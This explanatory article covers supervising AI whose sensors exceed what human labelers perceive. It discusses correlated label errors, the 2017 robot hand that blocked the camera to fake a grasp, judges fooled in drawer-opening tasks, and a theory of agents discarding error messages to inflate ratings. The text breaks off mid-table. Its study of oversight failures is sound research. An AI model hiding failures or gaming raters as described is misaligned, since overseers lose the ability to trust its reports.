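# Supervising AI systems that sense what human labelers cannot

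## Labels, sensors and what a labeler can miss

Many AI systems learn from human judgment. People label what photographs, scans, recordings or another program's outputs show, or rate how good they are, and engineers train a system to give the same answers. They usually test the system against the same kind of judgment. This works well when people can tell the right answer, but it becomes less reliable when the system receives signals people cannot perceive, such as radio echoes, light outside the visible range, or differences in brightness too faint for the eye. People then make mistakes repeatedly on the same sorts of cases. A system trained on their answers may copy these mistakes, overcome them or learn to exploit them, and people often cannot tell which has happened from a score computed with those same answers.

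### How human labels train and grade a system

The basic method is supervised learning, in which a program is given many examples that each pair an instance (an X-ray, say) with a label ("fracture" or "no fracture"). Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The labeler supplies the labels and can be a radiologist, a crowd worker or, quite often now, another AI model used in place of a person. Engineers hold back some of the labeled examples from training, then count how often the trained system's answers match their labels.

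Chatbots and other systems whose work has no single right answer also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers typically train a second model to predict those picks, then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF therefore rewards what raters approve of and does not penalize faults they cannot notice. Language models now make many of these comparisons too, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

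The reference standard is whatever answer the testers accept as right. Researchers often call it "ground truth", which implies that the answer is true. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews the reference standards used in 44 studies of AI systems for dental imaging. (Apical periodontitis is an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root that destroys the surrounding bone.) In 33 of the studies, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the system received, and in one more the reviewers could not tell what it was. Doing well in one of those 33 studies shows that a system agrees with dentists about images, but not necessarily that it finds the disease. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey chapter, defines a system's *risk* as how often it departs from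 the truth, and its *disagreement rate* as how often it departs from labels that may be wrong. Ordinary testing measures the disagreement rate.

Medical papers in particular report sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve (AUC). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite an evaluation in which a general-purpose AI model reached a sensitivity of 95% on dental radiographs with a specificity of about 13%, so it flagged nearly everything. Most systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC covers all possible cut-offs (the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms). It equals the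 probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three figures depend on the reference standard used to decide what counts as a true case.

### Three observation gaps

The difference between what a system receives as input and what its labeler can perceive is the observation gap.

Sometimes a sensor records something the labeler cannot perceive at all. A radio receiver can pick up reflections from a person behind a wall, a satellite camera can record the near-infrared light that healthy leaves reflect strongly, and pads on a robot's fingertips can measure pressure. A labeler working from ordinary video or a color photograph has to guess at anything that only these sensors recorded.

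In other cases, labelers can sense the kind of signal involved, but it is too fast or too fine for them. A vibration sensor on a motor may take a thousand readings a second. Video commonly runs at thirty frames a second, so the sensor takes more than thirty readings during a single frame. Medical detectors commonly record 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary monitor displays 256. With the full range on screen, sixteen recorded levels appear as one shade of gray, and a spot that differs from its surroundings by ten levels may not show up until the labeler narrows the display range.

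Labelers sometimes cannot see a signal even when the image containing it is displayed at full size. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a study of regions where a three-dimensional scan showed a dental lesion but the flat radiograph had looked clear. Measurements of fine texture in the flat radiograph separated those regions from healthy ones, so the image contained some trace of the disease that human readers did not report. Training a system on those readers' labels pushes it to ignore the texture.

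Labels can be wrong because neither the labeler nor the system has the necessary information, a problem that is easy to confuse with an observation gap. When researchers checked dental images of human cadavers against the tissue itself, a single digital radiograph revealed 27% of the diseased roots and a cone-beam CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray, revealed 89%. Much of what the radiograph misses is absent from the image, so neither a human nor a machine can find it there. A system given only that radiograph has no extra information with which to improve on a wrong label. In an observation gap, the system does have that information, and the labels can hold it back or mislead it.

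### Random mistakes and patterned ones

How much a wrong label matters depends on what made it wrong. A bored labeler who now and then clicks the wrong button makes random errors: every item runs the same risk. Errors can also depend on the class. Someone who often takes huskies for wolves, and seldom the reverse, spoils more of the husky labels, though any one husky runs the same risk as the next. And errors can depend on the individual case, for which *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is likelier to get a wrong label than a clear one. (There are abbreviations for all this, but they are treacherous. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), "noisy not at random" covers errors that depend on an item's features. Diochnos reserves the phrase for errors that an adversary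 chooses.)

Random errors do surprisingly little harm to training. Suppose that a yes/no label is wrong with probability η, whatever the item, and that a system's true error rate is R. The system disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so the expected disagreement rate is

R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, the expected number of disagreements rises with R, so the system with the fewest true errors also has the fewest expected disagreements. A learner that looks for the best match with the labels is therefore still looking for the system with the fewest true errors, but it needs more examples to find it.

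An observation gap produces errors that repeat, unlike random slips. Each case has a part v that the labeler can perceive and a part h that only the system's sensors pick up. The right answer depends on both, but the labeler's answer, apart from slips, depends only on v. Two cases with the same v and different h therefore get the same label even when their right answers differ, and the labeler is wrong about one of them. Which one depends on h, which is a property of the case itself, so the labeler would make the same mistake if shown that case again. *Generating the Ground Truth* (2023) uses this principle to build artificial data sets. It starts with every feature that determines the answer and then hides some of them, which turns certain labels into probabilities. Even a flawless labeler can then only pick the more likely answer, and is wrong in the minority of cases where another answer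 is right.

In a simulation built from a scan of a human jaw, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible on a radiograph below 1 mm at the incisors, 2 mm at the premolars and 3 mm at the molars. A lesion just over 2 mm across would therefore show at an incisor, but any reader, however skilled, would miss it at a molar. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern of repeated errors in graph data. The labels of a data set were corrupted ten times to count how often each item was mislabeled. Class-dependent errors were spread evenly across the items in a class, while item-dependent errors repeatedly fell on the same ones.

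The standard mathematical guarantees also do not hold here. The theory Diochnos surveys allows the error rate to vary from item to item, but a central version, Massart noise, requires the rate to stay below one half for every item. When the labeler cannot see the deciding feature, the error rate on the affected cases can be close to 100%. Methods for correcting noisy labels need either an assumption of this sort or some outside information.

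Wrong labels also do more damage when they are bunched together. Diochnos constructs an example in which an adversary flips just over half of the labels in some chosen regions of the data. If those regions hold 10% of the cases, only a little over 5% of all labels are flipped, but a learner that picks the best fit to the labels gets the entire 10% wrong. An observation gap can bunch errors in this way without an adversary.

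### Why more labelers may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable labelers is to ask several of them and take the majority answer. Take five labelers, each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94.

If five labelers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If a shared blind spot causes all of their mistakes, they are all right on the same 80% of cases. Every vote is then unanimous, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more labelers with the same blind spot doesn't help.

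Real groups tend to fall in between. If the blind spot covers 15% of cases and each labeler is right about 94% of the time on the rest, each is still right about 80% of the time overall. The vote of five is then right 84.8% of the time, and adding more labelers can't raise that above 85%.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first "jury theorem", an optimistic result about group verdicts, in 1785. As *Jury theorems* explains, results of this type usually assume that voters are competent and independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied what happens when jurors are not independent because they share the same evidence. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror examines that hair. An outsider who knows the truth and learns that ten jurors got it wrong should expect the eleventh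 to get it wrong too, because the evidence must be misleading. Dietrich and List proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically less than 1. In the example above, that probability was 85%.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey statistics to split the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the labeler's consistent tendencies, and momentary lapses from tiredness or distraction. Adding labelers can average out the lapses and individual tendencies, but not the error from the item's difficulty, which all the labelers share.

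Shared errors among real labelers are easiest to measure when the labelers are AI models, because researchers can run many of them on the same items. Hossain and colleagues had ten language-model judges choose between pairs of answers and compared the choices with trusted ones. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Even three leading models from different companies, each right 91–93% of the time, all erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Mixing strong and weak models provided more independent evidence, but on one of the two test sets the three strong models still had the more accurate majority vote.

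*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. Still, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks, whether its members are models or people. For example, two dentists can agree closely about an image that shows only a minority of the disease.

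### Scoring a system against a faulty reference

Wrong labels distort the exam as well as the training. Take a yes/no task, a system that is right 95% of the time and a reference standard that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815.

So the system scores 81.5%, which is below the reference's own accuracy of 85%. A second system that copies the reference, including its mistakes, scores 100%. The table adds a few more systems graded against the same reference.

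| System | Right answers, in truth | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| Very good, independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| Good, independent errors | 90% | 78% |
| As good as the reference, independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copy of the reference | 85% | 100% |

The right-hand column ranks the perfect system and those with independent errors in the correct order, although their scores are off. But it ranks the copy first, even though the copy is one of the two least accurate systems in the table. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) make a related complaint in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* that treating clinicians' assessments as the truth makes the clinicians' own performance the upper limit.

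A system's errors are usually partly correlated with those of the reference it is judged against. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated different degrees of correlation and found that independent errors commonly make a system look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. In a worked example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects only half of infected patients but never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80% of infected patients appears to detect 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the correlation among infected patients is 0.4.

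A system trained on labels made the same way as its test labels is more likely to share their errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary give a rough worst case. If dentists reading radiographs find 27% of the disease, and an AI system imitates them well enough to report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% against their readings, its sensitivity to the disease itself is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. They present this as a scenario because a real system might also catch some of the disease the dentists missed, and its score against the dentists would not show how much. One commercial dental product has been tested against both kinds of reference. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against readers of the same images and 47.9% against specialists who read three-dimensional scans without seeing the AI's output. The two studies differed in patients, size and design, so the drop cannot be attributed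 entirely to the change in reference.

A cleaner comparison changes only the reference. *False Confidence* (2026) did this in an audit of whether a model that outlines neck bones in medical images works equally well for different groups of patients. It graded the same outputs on 76 test images against two sets of outlines. The differences between groups were not statistically significant when the reference was experts' outlines (p = 0.27), but they were when the reference came from another model that had learned from some of the same expert labels (p = 0.026). The two models were very similar, so the scores varied about a quarter as much with the second reference, and a difference that the variation had hidden became detectable.

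The choice of reference labels can also change whether AI advice appears to help people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect AI model. Measured against the labels that came with the public image collection, the advice raised the students' accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%. They then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the images. The panel found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call, and on the other 27 the students' accuracy was 78.4% without advice and 80.8% with it, which was not a significant difference. The model had learned from the collection's labels, so where both missed the disease, students were marked right for accepting the model's error and wrong for correcting it. This evidence is weaker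 than it may look, because fewer images make any effect harder to detect and the three panelists often disagreed before they conferred. But the study does show how people can score well by trusting a model's errors when the reference labels contain the same errors.

### Classifiers and agents

Some of the cases ahead concern classifiers, which only make predictions about an input, such as a scan or a radio recording, and don't alter it. The labeler's blind spots come from the sensors, the screen and the human eye, so the classifier's outputs can't change them.

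An AI agent's actions partly determine what a labeler sees of its work. The labeler's view may depend on where a robot stands while it moves objects, or on what a software agent prints on the screen after running commands. Theorists treat this as a problem of partial observability, in which someone must judge a situation from observations that do not determine its true state. If training rewards the labeler's approval, an action that hides a failure can be rewarded as much as one that repairs it. The agent can then drift toward whichever is easier through trial and error, even without a plan to do so.

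## A robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the episode in a few sentences and an animation but doesn't report how often it happened.

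### How raters came to reward a false grasp

The training method, an early form of RLHF, comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, published the same year. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of clips that each lasted one to two seconds. They typically answered within three to five seconds, and could also call a tie or decline to compare. A reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a total reward R, fitted so that

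P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Clips of the robot's new behavior went back to the raters as training continued.

All points on a straight line from a camera's lens land on the same spot in the image, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random and sometimes passes in front of the ball. A rater will sensibly prefer that clip to one of a hand waving in empty space. If raters do so nine times in ten, the formula makes the false grasp's reward higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If they then compare the false grasp with a real one that looks the same, they split evenly and the difference in reward is zero. The robot therefore gains no extra reward by closing its fingers around the ball, which is also harder to discover by trial and error.

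The simulator had the exact positions of the hand and the ball, but the raters' choices did not depend on them. Even a reward model given those positions as input would have learned from the choices to ignore the distance between hand and ball along the line of sight.

The method did allow for rater error, but only for random slips: Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. They also trained several reward models and sent raters the clips on which the models disagreed most, but a second look at the same flat image produces the same mistake. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes a failure that more feedback could fix. When raters stopped early, one game-playing agent took to hitting a ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. A rater can recognize that as wrong. The false grasp looked right, so further feedback would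 have reinforced it. (Theorists now call such behavior deceptive inflation, which the next section covers.)

### Judging robots from video today

Robotics laboratories now run too many attempts for people to watch them all, so they often use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text, to judge whether each attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. The judges did well when the outcome was plain from which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On a set of assembly tasks, none exceeded 60%. A majority vote of the three strongest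 judges scored only 55% on those tasks, as one would expect if they make the same mistakes.

Newer models do better, at least on easier material. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human judges on 86% of attempts at simulated kitchen tasks. Specialized training can raise accuracy further, but mainly on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of the robot model used in training. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, the AUC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model Chen started from.

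Many of these judges are biased toward "success", which is the more dangerous error if a robot will learn from their verdicts. *Guardian* (2025) describes a purpose-built judge that recognized 91% of successful attempts but only 76% of failed ones. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026) that resembles the 2017 incident, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut using only a vision-language model's verdicts. The robot's reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task.

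That failure is easy to notice if somebody checks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that is harder to catch. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using a reward model called Robometer that scores video frames. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of the drawers raised successes by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer openings. Robometer had passed the usual check, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. Most failures in that test were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to score low. For telling successes from wrong-drawer openings, its AUC was 0.54, close to chance.

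The video did show which drawer had opened, so this was a failure of judgment and not of the camera. The mathematics applies to the false grasp all the same. In an idealized form of training that penalizes straying from the robot's initial behavior,

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a robot at first grasps the ball in 1% of attempts, seems to grasp it in 10% and does neither in 89%. Real and apparent grasps earn the same score, and training multiplies the weight of both by 20. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the shares are about 6%, 65% and 29%. Real grasps have become six times as common, which looks like progress, and false ones still outnumber them ten to one.

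### When other sensors contradict the picture

Some facts about a grasp leave little or no trace on video. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) recorded five people handling objects while wearing a head camera and a glove with pressure sensors, then asked four vision-language models questions such as which of two bottles held more liquid. The models were right 66.4% of the time when the answer was visible, for instance through clear plastic, and 49.8% when it was hidden, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a text summary of the glove's readings raised accuracy on the hidden cases to 62.9%. With the readings and no video, the models scored 68.7%, so the video seems to have misled them.

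Video shows whether a robot is touching something better than it shows how hard. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tried to predict measured forces from the internal representations of 13 models trained on images or video. Most representations showed when contact occurred, but the best accounted for at most 17% of the variation in contact force. A grip that is too weak can therefore look like a good one until the robot lifts. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot hand picking objects out of clutter by vision alone succeeded in 14 of 25 trials, and often didn't detect a bad grip until it came up empty. With touch and force sensors, the hand could detect weak or lopsided contact and adjust its grip before lifting.

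A robot's body sensors can also miss failures that a camera would show. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot whose success check used only its joint sensors. Among the attempts that passed the check, 47.6% of cube transfers and 31.8% of peg insertions had actually failed. A classifier trained on joint velocities caught 65% of the failed insertions, while one trained on an image of the final scene caught 94%. For cube transfers, a classifier using joint velocities caught 97% of the failures, but it relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which Bedi expects noise to hide on a real robot.

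### When the demonstrator knows more than the robot

Robots also learn by copying demonstrations, where the label is whatever the demonstrator did. The person may then perceive something that the robot does not, which reverses the observation gap. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) studies what happens when the demonstrator, the equipment recording the demonstration and the learner all have different sensors.

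Their example uses highway recordings made by drones, which do not capture indicator lights. A driver approaches a slower car in the next lane. If that car signals, the driver brakes and the car pulls out. Otherwise, the driver accelerates and the car stays in its lane. In the recordings, the driver sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates for no apparent reason. Although every recorded action was correct, a self-driving car that copies this behavior without the light will brake equally often, but at random. If the light is on in 30% of encounters, the self-driving car will fail to brake in 70% of those, or 21% of all encounters, while the other car pulls out in front of it.

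The light determines what both cars do, and in the recordings the slower car never pulls out when the driver accelerates. Someone who didn't know about the light might make a second mistake and conclude that accelerating keeps the slower car in its lane.

Etesami and Geiger show that the driver's rule is sometimes recoverable. Write a for the action, d for what the driver perceived and s for what the recording shows. Then

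P(a, s) = Σ P(s | d) P(a, d), summed over all d.

The recordings supply the left-hand side, and knowledge of the sensors supplies P(s | d). The result is a set of linear equations for P(a, d), how often each action went with each thing the driver perceived. If the recording distinguishes as many situations as the driver did, and no equation is redundant, there is one solution. If it distinguishes fewer, as when the light is missing, many rules fit the same data. The engineer then needs outside knowledge to choose among them, and even the right rule won't help a car that cannot detect the light.

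Driving researchers create a similar mismatch on purpose. Because human demonstrations are costly, they often have a program with access to the simulator's full state drive, then train a second program to copy it using camera and other sensor data. The first program may brake for something outside the second one's field of view. *LEAD* (2025) reduces this mismatch by restricting the information the first program can use. This makes its actions easier to copy, but then neither program reacts to the hazard outside the second one's view.

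### Which remedies close the gap

OpenAI addressed the false grasp by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth, and reported that this solved that particular problem. The lines made visible the depth information that the simulator already had. They would not have helped raters detect a hand that surrounded the ball without gripping it.

Extra cameras do the same job on a physical robot, since a side view shows the space between a ball and a hand that is only in front of it. OpenAI used three cameras for a later robot hand, described in *Learning dexterity*, to deal with ambiguous and blocked views. PROVE, the judge built by Lyu and colleagues, first writes down what success should look like in that particular kitchen, then uses three views at six moments near the end of each attempt. It agreed with human judges on 96.8% of attempts, but they also worked from images.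 If a failure does not show in any view, PROVE and the human judges can agree that the attempt succeeded, so for contact and force the extra cameras mostly change which failures go unnoticed.

Contact sensors supply the missing information. *TaRL* (2026) derives rewards from the touch readings of successful demonstrations, and adding them to training raised a real robot's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. The benefit depends on the task. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), touch raised success at retrieving objects from an opaque bag by 60 percentage points when the robot had no wrist camera, but made no difference to placing a rigid block. Touch also misses some errors, since the handle of the wrong drawer may feel just like the handle of the right one. In *TaRL*, combining the two kinds of reward worked better than touch alone.

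Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to leave what the rater sees unchanged and reinterpret the feedback. If developers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, not of what the hand really did. The proposal is still theoretical, and it requires developers to work out what raters believe instead of showing them what really happened.

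A simulator records every position and contact force, but someone still has to write the rule that decides from those numbers whether an attempt succeeded. Lyu and colleagues found that the built-in success checks of a widely used kitchen simulator agreed with people on only 69% of attempts, well below the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol working from images. One check passed a mug lying on its side because it was near the coffee dispenser. The rule is easy to write for a drawer, which is either open far enough or not, and in that case the simulator's record did close the gap. Physical robots have no such record, but they can benefit from training that used one. Luo and colleagues tested their drawer-opening programs on a real arm and found that training on the simulator's record raised success from 10.8% to 20.0%, while wrong-drawer openings rose only from 8.3% to 10.0%. After training on Robometer's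 scores instead, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials.

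## A software agent that hides its error messages: the theory of feedback on partial views

A software agent can mislead a rater much as the robot hand did, and the case is easier to analyze because a small example has only a few possible outcomes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) builds a general theory of RLHF under partial observability around one such example. An agent installs software on a computer and knows everything that happens there, but the rater reads only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it.

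### A log with a missing line

The agent's job is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers and lets programs run on a graphics card. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with an extra instruction that discards any error messages. The log always records a successful installation, but it records a failed one only if the agent didn't discard the error messages. So when a log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

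The theory needs a few definitions. The observation function O gives the log that each run of the agent produces. The rater's belief B(run | log) is the probability the rater assigns to each run after reading a log. The return G is what a run is really worth to the rater. The return as it looks to the rater is the average of G under that belief:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | O(run)) G(run′), summed over every possible run′.

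A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it makes some runs more common than others. J is the average of G over a policy's runs, and J_obs is the average of G_obs.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare logs according to the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, with G_obs in place of the clips' total rewards. This assumption is generous, because real raters are less consistent than the formula. Under it, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. RLHF therefore trains the agent to maximize J_obs, while the rater wants a high J.

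In the example, working drivers earn 1 point, working CUDA earns 10 and a failed attempt loses 5. A hidden failure loses a further r points because the rater dislikes concealment. Let q be the rater's suspicion, the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure when CUDA does not appear in the log.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
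| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | 1 − q(5 + r) |
| CUDA installed, with or without error messages switched off | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − q(5 + r) |

### When hiding the error pays

Discarding error messages changes the log only when the installation fails. The rater then scores a silent log at 1 − q(5 + r) and a logged error at −4, so hiding looks better when

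1 − q(5 + r) > −4, which is the same as q < 5 / (5 + r).

This condition does not depend on the chance that the installation succeeds. If the extra penalty for concealment is 1 point, the rater's suspicion has to exceed 83% before honesty scores higher. The threshold falls to 50% with a penalty of 5 points and to 20% with a penalty of 20. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents under many combinations of penalty and suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts.

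High suspicion also causes problems. If CUDA installs with probability p, attempting it is worthwhile only when 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3. Below that, the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping always produces a silent log, whereas an attempt with the errors discarded produces either a silent log or a visible success. The attempt therefore looks better than stopping to any rater, however suspicious. A trusting rater ends up with an agent that hides its failures, while a suspicious rater ends up with one that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that it is hiding nothing. The table gives one case of each, with r = 1.

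| Policy after the drivers | J, if p = 50% | J_obs, if also q = 50% | J, if p = 10% | J_obs, if also q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install with errors discarded | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

(Bold marks the highest number in each column.)

In Lang and colleagues' companion example, the agent cannot hide errors, but RLHF still selects the wrong policy. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which confirms a success but produces a long printout that the rater would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the printout, the best policy is to install NumPy with the default log. RLHF never selects this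 policy, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log as a success and carries no risk of an error message. If the rater interprets silence as success more than 30% of the time, the agent learns to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. Below 30%, it learns to use verbose logging.

These failures all depend on a mismatch between the rater's beliefs and the agent's behavior. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly from it. A rater who knew that the agent always discards errors would treat a log without errors as a sign of failure, so hiding them would no longer improve the agent's rating. During training, however, the policy keeps changing, and a rater can't identify it from a few logs.

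### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater overrates a run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underrates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). At least one of these is always zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are their averages over the runs of a policy π, and π* is the policy that is really best.

A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to π* when raters overrate it more, E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*), and it also looks better to them, J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). Discarding the error messages is an example. When p and q are both 50%, raters overrate that policy by 1.5 points on average and do not overrate open installation at all.

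Overjustification means that raters underrate π less than π*, and that π is also worth less: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The agent that openly attempts an installation with a 10% chance of success fits this definition because it gives up 3.5 points of real value to avoid an underestimate of 5.4 points. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

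Their main theorem is that a policy that looks better than π* but is worth less must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, whether the rater overrates it, underrates it or gets it right. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π looks better and is worth less,

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] > 0.

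Rearranging the terms by policy and substituting the previous equation turns this into

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, raters overrate π more than they overrate π*. Since π also looks better by assumption, this is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, raters underrate π less than they underrate π*. Since π is also worth less by assumption, this is overjustification.

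The proof does not depend on logs or computers, so it also covers a robot whose weak grip does not show on camera. It can be stretched to cover classifiers. If training on dentists' labels teaches a system to leave out lesions that it detects but dentists cannot see, the system meets both definitions, although it is not deceiving anybody in the ordinary sense. The definitions concern errors in the ratings and do not require intent to cause them.

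The theorem does not show how often any of this happens. It applies to a policy that maximizes J_obs, but real training may stop well short of that. The link to RLHF also assumes that a given outcome always looks the same to the rater.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which raters cannot avoid the problem by choosing more cleverly. An agent can press one of three buttons. Button A gives a poor outcome. Button C usually gives a much better outcome than button B, but the two look identical to the rater, and C occasionally gives A's outcome instead. If the raters prefer the look of B and C, the agent learns to press B, which produces that look every time. If they prefer the look of A, it learns to press A, so the raters cannot teach it to press C whichever look they prefer.

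### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. Suppose developers correct this mistake, know the rater's beliefs exactly and collect unlimited comparisons. They can then work out the average return the rater expects for each log. In the CUDA example there are five possible logs and eight possible runs, so the beliefs form a matrix **B** with five rows and eight columns, and the averages are the product **B**G, where G lists the runs' returns. Adding any G′ with **B**G′ = 0 to the returns leaves all of the rater's choices unchanged.

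Not every such change is possible, because a run's return must be the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. Lang and colleagues call the changes that pass both tests the *ambiguity*. They prove that feedback determines the returns only up to a constant and the ambiguity.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. If the rater considers both equally likely, the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. Each is actually worth 10, but values of 9.4 for a success with errors shown and 10.6 for one with errors hidden would fit the feedback just as well. When the chance of success is 50% and r = 1, a system that had learned those values would expect 0.5 × 10.6 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.3 points from installing CUDA with errors hidden, and 0.5 × 9.4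 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.2 from installing it with errors shown. It would therefore keep hiding its failures, even with a perfect model of the rater.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The silent log again mixes two possibilities, but the rater's choices between other logs determine the value of stopping after Python, and subtraction then gives the value of a quiet success.

As a test, Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew, once with ordinary RLHF and once with a version that accounted for those beliefs.

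| Task and chance of success | Rater's reading of a silent log | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
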